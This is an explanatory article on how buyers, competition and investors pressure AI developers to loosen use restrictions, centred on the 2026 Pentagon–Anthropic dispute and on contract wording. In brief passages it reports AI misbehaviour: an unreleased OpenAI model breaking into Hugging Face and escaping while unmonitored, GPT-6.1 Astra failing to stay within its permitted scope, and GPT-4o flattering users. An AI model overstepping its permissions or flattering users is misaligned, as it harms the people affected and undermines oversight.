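# Refusing to supply AI without ethical limits: commercial pressure, the researcher's choice, and promises made in research

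## What a buyer asks for when it asks for AI without limits

Companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually attach rules to their use. A developer may forbid its customers to track people with a language model, for example, or may train the model to decline certain requests. Each such rule is a use restriction: it forbids or conditions a particular use of a system. The press often calls the firmest ones "red lines". Some buyers want systems without them, and the buyer can be a company, an investor or a government. The developer then has to decide whether to supply the system on those terms. A refusal is a decision to decline the deal or the work, whether an individual researcher makes it or a whole company does. (A model that declines a user's request is a separate matter, a model refusal.)

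In early 2026, a dispute of this kind became public between the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his officials 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Such a term lets the buyer use a system for anything the law permits, with no further restriction from the seller. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

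Hegseth's reasons concerned speed and authority. His memorandum treats military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not fully do what their makers intend. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that the Pentagon had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. His point about authority is a serious one because an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters for its wars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected on narrower grounds, because he thought that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance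 that existing law does not address.

### Five things a buyer can pay for

"Buying AI" covers several transactions, and the seller's power after the sale depends heavily on which one it is.

The least a buyer can ask for is access to a model that runs on the seller's servers. The seller can then block some requests, change the rules later or end the service. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a purchase of this kind. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon's classified work only through the cloud and runs its own safety filters, the software around a model that blocks some requests or answers. The company argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would need the model on board. That holds for a drone that carries its own model. It is less clear that it holds for a model in a data centre that helps choose the drone's targets,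 and there OpenAI has to rely on its filters and its contract.

A supplier has much less control over a copy that runs on the buyer's own network. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon's systems in this way, and the court found that once the model was there, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic had to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before using it. In the fullest version of such a sale, the supplier hands over the weights, the numbers that a model has learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model anywhere and retrain it.

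Some buyers want a custom model. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, it "refuses less" with sensitive or classified material. The demand for such versions is often reasonable, because limits that suit the general public can get in a specialist's way. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude and ran into refusals. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

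A buyer of AI can also be paying for the labour of engineers who had no part in negotiating the contract, which is easy to overlook. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the outlet sued to obtain. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon for up to $200 million. They also agreed to brief officials on where the technology was heading, comment on military AI strategy and join simulated crises. An amendment of 27 February 2026 goes further and places OpenAI engineers inside the military, possibly in combatant commands.

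Finally, a buyer can acquire the whole company, as Google did in 2014 with DeepMind, a London AI laboratory. The new owner gets the models, the data and the employment contracts, along with authority over the rules. It can then drop any restriction the laboratory set for itself, unless the sellers secured that restriction in the terms of sale.

### Four places where a limit can sit

A contract clause gives the seller the right to object, stop supplying or go to court if the buyer breaks it. Removing the clause takes away that right but doesn't change how the model works. Anthropic's two restrictions were clauses of this kind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means to enforce. A clause can also remain in the contract but have little force. Google's agreement with the Pentagon of April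 2026 contains wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, dismissed this wording as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

A published usage policy lists the uses a developer forbids to its customers in general. It binds customers only because they agree to it, so legally it is close to a contract, but a developer can usually rewrite its own policy without asking anyone, and the change reaches many customers at once. OpenAI's terms ruled out "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a comparable ban the year after, according to The Intercept. When a developer deletes a public ban, outsiders can no longer hold it to that text. A developer can also keep more than one version of its policy. Anthropic,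 a company with "red lines", had already accommodated its buyer by allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence in its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers.

Training and safety filters limit what a model does regardless of what the contract says. If they are removed, the model answers requests it used to decline. Google's agreement commits the company to help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Whoever runs the system can switch a filter off, but copies of the model keep the behaviour it learned in training, and changing that generally takes more training.

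A limit set in training can also worry a buyer, because reading the contract won't reveal it. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in the Associated Press article *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

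The fourth limit is monitoring after delivery. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Without monitoring, the other limits may all remain in place, but the seller does not learn of a breach. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

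Contracts with nearly the same wording can set quite different terms. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", with some listed exclusions, but kept control of its filters and could see the traffic. Google accepted "any lawful government purpose" and agreed to adjust its filters on request. Anthropic held out for stricter wording than either, though it had no way to see whether the Pentagon kept to it. OpenAI claims that its arrangement has more guardrails than Anthropic's, which is plausible with respect to enforcement. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the contract before releasing it to The Intercept.

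### Who can refuse, and at what moment

An independent researcher is freest to refuse before signing, when she owes the buyer nothing and loses only the fee. A contractor who stops midway has already promised work, so she has to withdraw under the contract's terms, and the buyer may keep whatever it has received. In February 2026, Google left a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A prize challenge is presumably easier to leave than an ordinary supply contract.

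An employee assigned the work did not make the deal and controls only her own labour. She can object, ask for another project or resign, but the work will normally go on without her unless many colleagues do the same or management listens. In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that news of Google's agreement came out hours later. Pichai could have withheld his approval, though he answers to a board and to owners who may overrule him.

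Only the company can withhold the product itself, so its refusal draws the heaviest response. Anthropic already held its July 2025 contract when it declined the new terms, and it offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. Hegseth made two conflicting threats that a private buyer could not carry out. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a government finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts, and he went on to do so. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

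A seller that refuses to keep supplying a model can withhold new versions and technical help, but it cannot take back a copy the buyer already has. Hegseth's order kept Claude in military service for up to six months. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

### The main events by date

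The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the court dates for the Washington case.

- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- 2018: Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.
- February 2025: Google drops its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance from its principles.
- July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI sign prototype contracts with the Pentagon.
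- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders any-lawful-use terms for AI contracts.
- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses".
- 26 February 2026: Amodei refuses in a public statement.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Pentagon.
- 2 March 2026: OpenAI announces added wording against domestic surveillance.
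- 4 March 2026: Anthropic receives its formal designation, in a letter dated the day before.
- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sues in California and in Washington.
- 13 March 2026: OpenAI and Google employees file a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities.
- 26 March 2026: Judge Rita Lin in California rules for Anthropic at a first stage, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.
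- 8 April 2026: the Washington appeals court declines to suspend the designation while it hears the case.
- 28 April 2026: the press reports Google's agreement on classified work.
- 27 August 2026: the California court rules that the government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic.
- 25 September 2026: the Washington court upholds a parallel designation under another statute, by two votes to one.
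- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case.
- 18 November 2026: the government opposes a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

### An invented example: the speech model

Few researchers will negotiate with a defence ministry, but the same questions come up in much smaller deals. In one invented case, three researchers have trained a speech model on recordings from 4,000 volunteers. The consent form the volunteers signed allows only the detection of illness and forbids anyone to identify the speakers. Voice features that help reveal a disease can also help tell one person from another, so the researchers put a filter around the model to block speaker identification. A security firm now offers them 3 million dollars for the weights. It wants to use them for any lawful purpose, without the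 filter.

The firm is asking for a copy to run on its own machines, where the researchers could not see how it used the model. The contract would not restrict use, and the filter would be removed. A firm with the weights and competent engineers could probably remove the filter itself, so leaving it in place would mostly just slow the firm down. The consent form, by contrast, is a research promise, meaning a commitment about the use of research, data or a system. The researchers made it to the volunteers long before the firm appeared. The three researchers have not yet signed or sent anything, and refusing would cost them the 3 million dollars.

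## How commercial pressure loosens safety limits, and how to recognise it

If the three researchers turn down the security firm, it can take its 3 million dollars to another laboratory with a similar model. The researchers know this, and the firm will probably remind them. Much of the commercial pressure on safety limits comes from this threat of losing business to a competitor, but it can also come from a large customer, a government, investors, users or the shares that employees own. People under such pressure seldom propose to give up on safety, but they compare the money a limit costs this quarter with a harm that may never happen or may fall on somebody else.

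### Rivals who will sell without the limit

When a buyer tells a seller that a competitor's terms allow more uses, the seller expects to lose the contract, and perhaps later ones too, because the competitor will gain experience and contacts from the work. It also expects the buyer to get an unrestricted system anyway. Its managers can then tell themselves that keeping the safety limit loses money and protects nobody.

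Google faced this pressure over Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that its employees protested against in 2018. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition, Google let the contract expire, and the data-analysis company Palantir took it over. The contract was worth a few million dollars, while Palantir's Maven investment has since grown to $13 billion. These figures must be persuasive in a sales meeting, but they prove less than they seem to, because nobody knows how large Google's part would have become. The principles that Google adopted after the protest also ruled out weapons work for almost seven years.

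### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Its model is simple enough to follow with school algebra.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by cutting corners. When µ is small,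 a weak team can beat a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all have settled on the same s. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

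s = µ / (en)

This holds while µ is smaller than en. Above that point, every team chooses full safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80 per cent. No team gains an advantage, because all cut safety equally and each still wins with probability 1/n. Each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 under full safety to 0.25 with two teams, and from 0.2 to 0.04 with five. Every team would prefer a race in which all chose full safety, but no team can bring that about by being careful alone.

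Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
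| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every row. Adding teams raises it throughout the table, although the effect can reverse when information is private and µ is larger. Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. In 2013 the three authors thought that real teams were close to the top row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish test scores with each release have since moved some way down the table.

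The model leaves out a good deal. It has one finish line and one prize, and the teams move only once, without communicating. They all feel the same enmity, and no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless winner. Above all, the model assumes that giving up safety always makes a team faster, and it matters how much faster. OpenAI provides one real figure. One of its unreleased AI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to its computing bill. A rival that skips such monitoring saves that money, which is a real advantage but hardly enough to decide a race by itself.

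We can adapt the model of a race to invent something to the case of a buyer who asks for looser terms. Let c be the quality of the product and s the strictness of its limits, and suppose the buyer chooses the seller with the highest c − s. A seller with a much better product can keep its limits and still win the sale, while sellers with similar products loosen theirs to compete. In the race, a reckless winner suffers from the disaster it causes. A company that sells surveillance tools is mostly not a target of them, so it has even less reason to stop loosening its limits.

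### When competitors can hold a limit together

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not usually compete by lowering safety standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, suggests that the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalise drug companies for their failures. These pressures are weaker on AI companies because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators have trouble measuring it. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant kept in jail because of a biased risk score.

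The three authors accept that competition can reduce safety, citing a later version of the race model, but they doubt that it must. Being first may bring no lasting advantage, because a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The race may also go on indefinitely, with companies trying to stay ahead but no final prize to win. They describe the situation as a collective action problem, in which all would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. Cooperating, in their sense, only requires a company to maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety while it competes over everything else.

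Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make this easier:

- Developers trust one another.
- All of them gain a lot if all cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that breaks ranks gains little.
- All of them suffer if everybody breaks ranks.

The market for military AI in early 2026 met these conditions poorly. Anthropic stood to lose a great deal by refusing alone, and any competitor that accepted the Pentagon's terms could take over the work. The shared loss was real but uncertain and distant. A common position among the suppliers would have changed these incentives, but a joint refusal to sell could raise problems under competition law, which exists partly to stop sellers from acting together against a buyer.

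That law exists for a good reason. Companies in a price war would also all be better off if none of them cut prices, but customers benefit when they do. A buyer can fairly see a use restriction as another unwelcome condition that competition should remove. Askell and colleagues draw the line at harm to outsiders. Competition does good when it removes a limit that only inconveniences the buyer, but competition among sellers cannot be relied on to set the right level for a limit that protects people who have no say in the contract.

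Opinions also differ on openness. In the race model, the danger usually rises when companies know how close their rivals are. But cooperation requires some of the same information, because a company can't trust a promise it can't check. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Sharing evidence about safeguards probably adds less to the danger than sharing evidence about capability.

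### One customer, a government, the investors

A company that depends on a single customer can loosen a limit even when it faces no competitor. The customer comes to provide a large share of revenue, and the company hires people and builds facilities to serve it. When the contract comes up for renewal, the customer asks the company to remove a restriction. By then, refusing would mean laying off colleagues, and the account manager has become the customer's advocate inside the company.

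In the clearest AI example, the company depended little on the customer. In February 2026 Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of about $14 billion. The Pentagon's $200 million contract, even if paid in full in one year, would have been under 1.5 per cent of that, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. Good cases of a laboratory giving way to one dominant customer are harder to find, perhaps because such negotiations stay private.

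A government can make keeping a limit cost a company far more than the government's own contract is worth, as Hegseth did when he threatened Anthropic with a supply-chain-risk designation. Private customers may then hesitate to buy from the company too, so it has to weigh the limit against its whole business. Other suppliers watch what happens to it. OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though the timing does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear.

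Investors can attach conditions to their money. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn and put a non-profit in charge, so that profit would not override its mission. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, and it disclosed that the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring that October and dropped the cap. The non-profit kept formal control, however, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The cap was meant to protect safety decisions from this kind of pressure, though it did not itself restrict how the AI could be used.

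A company preparing to go public wants its accounts to show new shareholders steady growth, so a safety limit that loses revenue is most expensive in the months before the share sale. Going public can also help preserve safety limits, because a public company has to disclose serious risks and shareholders may sue if it hides them.

### Users who leave, and staff who stay

The team behind a chatbot tracks how many people return each day and how they rate the answers. Those numbers reflect the complaints and abandoned conversations a safety limit causes, but not the harm it prevents, because harm that never happened isn't recorded. The looser version will therefore keep scoring better in tests, even if everyone on the team cares about safety.

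In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traced the problem partly to a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements and user trials looked good. Giving more weight to what users liked had weakened a limit that nobody had decided to drop.

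At Meta, by contrast, staff put the looser limit in writing. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2025) described internal standards that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Horwitz also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. That complaint would link the rules to a desire for engagement, but the report of it relies on unnamed sources.

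The pressure to loosen limits is more open when a company is losing users to model refusals. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that restrictions meant to protect people in mental distress had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many others. He said that OpenAI now had better tools for handling distress and would relax the restrictions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times (2025), reported that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff in an internal message that the safer model was not connecting with users, and set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Both accounts may be true. Better tools can justify a looser rule, just as the public health agency whose requests Claude refused had good reason to ask for fewer refusals. But when a company sets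 a growth target in the same month as it argues that looser limits are safe, somebody without a stake in the target should check the argument.

Pay can discourage employees from objecting. Laboratories give much of it in shares that employees earn over several years, and they add bonuses for staying. An engineer who resigns over a contract gives up the shares not yet earned, while one who stays and argues may lower the value of everybody's shares. Kelsey Piper of Vox (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, found that departing OpenAI employees could lose even the shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's earned shares back, and the company dropped the condition. Fear can silence people even without such a clause. According to The Next Web, about a third of the Google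 employees who signed the April 2026 letter against classified work asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

### How three companies rewrote their commitments

A company usually writes its firmest rule before the rule restricts any of its business. When a product or customer later comes close to breaking it, someone proposes a small change, such as an exception or the word "appropriate". The next editor compares the new draft with the latest version, and hardly anybody checks the original. Three companies' published texts show how much a rule can loosen this way, and each company gave competition as a reason.

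Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with promises of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The Next Web reported that Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Employees could check a proposed project against the old list, but under the new text the result depends on who decides what is appropriate.

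The sales also happened in steps. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. Its Gemini model powered the Pentagon's own AI service from December 2025, and in March 2026 Gemini agents reached the department's unclassified networks. The classified agreement followed a month later. Someone who objected only to the last step would have had to explain how it differed from the one before.

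Anthropic's change concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and not its rules for customers, which are in a separate usage policy. The company had originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to the text quoted by PC Gamer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the same duty in the policy that Anthropic replaced. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave the company his deadline over military use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

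The reasoning closely follows the race model. If one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic changed its promise because it expected careless rivals, before any rival had forced it to.

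In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with the aim of having outsiders review it. It also promised to set public safety goals and grade itself against them, and it took on some commitments that apply only when competitors do the same. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this freedom gives outsiders much less to hold the company to than its earlier duty to pause did. The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and keeps the appendix on competitors.

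OpenAI changed its rules a year earlier to take account of its competitors. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers the case in which another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

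Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter form of the clause, which read only "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions in the full text address part of that criticism, and they are stricter than Anthropic's reasoning in one way, since OpenAI has to wait until a competitor has acted. The last condition is weaker than it looks, because if a company only has to stay above the least careful developer, its own minimum falls whenever that developer's does.

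In August 2026 OpenAI announced a further rewrite of its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates back to 2023. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged its Astra model by its April 2025 framework and found that the model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. That framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had held back some of the training in August and then presented stronger safeguards for the release. It therefore applied the rule in some form, but OpenAI itself wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it, and it stood to earn money from a favourable judgement.

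### When companies kept a limit at a cost

On 11 February 2026, Google told the US government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million drone-swarm contest in which it had already advanced. It cited a lack of resources, but according to The Next Web, records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal became public in April, on the same day that Google confirmed its classified agreement.

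This is good evidence that an internal review can stop a project, but weaker evidence that the market rewards restraint. The whole prize fund was about 0.04 per cent of the $240 billion order backlog at Google's cloud business, so the limit cost the company very little. Google would presumably have announced the decision if it had expected customers or investors to admire it. Instead it gave a more mundane reason, perhaps to avoid offending a customer with much larger contracts to give. The review also stopped only the product built for drones, and general access to Gemini went ahead on networks where Google cannot see what the military does with it.

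OpenAI gave up potential revenue and attention when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and gave competitors time to catch up. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved its planned October release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had permission to work in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company was holding the model back to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases.

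However, OpenAI had its own reasons to wait. A model that oversteps its permissions can damage the customer who runs it, and the Hugging Face break-in had just shown that such behaviour also harms the company responsible. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. After an accident like that, caution serves the company's commercial interest. The two diverge again when a system does exactly what the buyer wants and the harm falls on someone else, as with surveillance. The shelved release therefore offers little reassurance that companies will keep limits on such uses.

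OpenAI itself does not seem to expect caution to be profitable. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI acknowledged that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had hurt it competitively. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that developers who put safety first would not fall behind. A company that has just lost ground by pausing has an interest in slowing its rivals too, but the analysis by Askell and colleagues would also support common standards, because a shared rule reduces what any one company loses by following it.

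### Signs an insider can observe

Employees usually see a safety limit weaken before the public does. Each of the following signs can have an innocent explanation, but several together are reason to send a written question to whoever is responsible for the rule.

- A rule changes from "we will not" to "we may", "where appropriate" or "we aim to", and nobody can name a case that the new wording would still forbid.
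- The team tracks refusals, complaints and daily users, but has no measure of the harm that the limit prevents.
- Managers announce a launch date or promise a signing before the safety review has finished, and testers' doubts go into a file without delaying anything.
- Someone justifies a change by what a competitor does, but nobody has checked whether the competitor really does it.
- The company gives outsiders one reason for a decision and its own staff another. Google did this even when it was keeping a limit, so the sign shows only that someone expects the real reason to be costly.
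- A customer gets its own version of the policy, and the people who maintain the general version have not read it.
- Monitoring is missing from a new system because somebody assumed that the system was too weak to need it.
- Colleagues who used to object in meetings now do so only in private, or mention when their next shares are due.

Dates help show whether a company loosened a safety rule because of evidence or commercial pressure. If the evidence existed before the customer asked or growth slowed, the change may simply be an improvement. An insider can check when the evidence first appeared and ask what result would have led the company to keep the rule. If nobody can describe such a result, the evidence probably played little part in the decision.

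## How to read the contract: which clauses keep a limit and which give it away

Once a buyer puts its demand into a contract, the wording matters more than either side's motives, because an official or a judge will apply the words if the two sides disagree. A researcher doesn't need a law degree to read one closely. Much of the work is noticing words such as "should", "appropriate" and "applicable", and asking what the seller could do if the buyer ignored the rest of the contract.

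### The Pentagon's instruction

The 2026 dispute began with a demand on the fifth page of Hegseth's January memorandum, where he directs his under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department of War buys AI services. He allowed 180 days for this, which ended on 8 July. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he argues that ideological "tuning" keeps a model from answering truthfully and that a seller's usage policy may get in the way of lawful military work. A page earlier he tells his staff to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war".

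He does not define "lawful" or name anyone to decide whether a particular use is lawful. Existing law leaves significant gaps on domestic surveillance with AI and on autonomous weapons, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). Anything the law does not forbid is lawful, so an any-lawful-use term gives the buyer the most freedom where lawmakers have not yet acted.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published its standard clause. A law-firm note on LexBlog said the wording was not yet public, and the contract templates that the Pentagon issued in October 2026 concern a different demand, for "unbiased" AI. The closest public equivalent is a March 2026 draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software for the US government. The legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026) reported that the draft required sellers to grant an irrevocable licence to use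 an AI system for any lawful government purpose. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), it also barred sellers from withholding an output because of their own discretionary policies, and it overrode sales terms that the government had already accepted. Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Pentagon was considering similar conditions.

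GSA narrowed the clause after companies objected. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the version in force since 19 October applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data directly. The clause still overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, including terms that a user accepts with a click, as the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports. A seller that relies on its published usage policy should look for a clause like this first, because the policy does not bind the customer where the two conflict.

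### What three companies agreed to

A seller's power to restrict how the government uses its AI depends on how the government buys it, the type of contract and the terms the two sides negotiate, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all started from similar prototype agreements in July 2025, so the differences between them probably come mostly from negotiation.

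The public knows more about some of these contracts than others. OpenAI published a selection of its own clauses. The news site The Information obtained Google's wording through a leak. The government gave The Intercept its 400 pages with large parts blacked out and had not yet produced the terms on which Google and xAI serve classified networks.

Anthropic's terms were the simplest, because its two prohibitions applied whether or not the law allowed the use. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator thezvi wrote that the company was content to continue under its existing contract but also willing to see it end, and called the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful use" highly unusual. A flat prohibition is strongly worded because it still applies when Congress or the Pentagon changes the rules, but in practice Anthropic could neither see a breach nor stop one.

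OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the ban does not apply. The main rule, Pentagon directive 3000.09, calls for testing and human judgement but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his instructions, and he created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that no statute imposes. He did not mention the directive, and the board may never waive it, but nothing in the published clause would prevent the board from doing so.

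OpenAI answers this worry by stating that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Those words are a considerable protection if the signed text contains them, but the clauses OpenAI chose to publish do not clearly do so. They date the directive, 25 January 2023, but refer to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" (the law on foreign intelligence surveillance) are part of the statutes' names, which lawyers ordinarily take to include later amendments.

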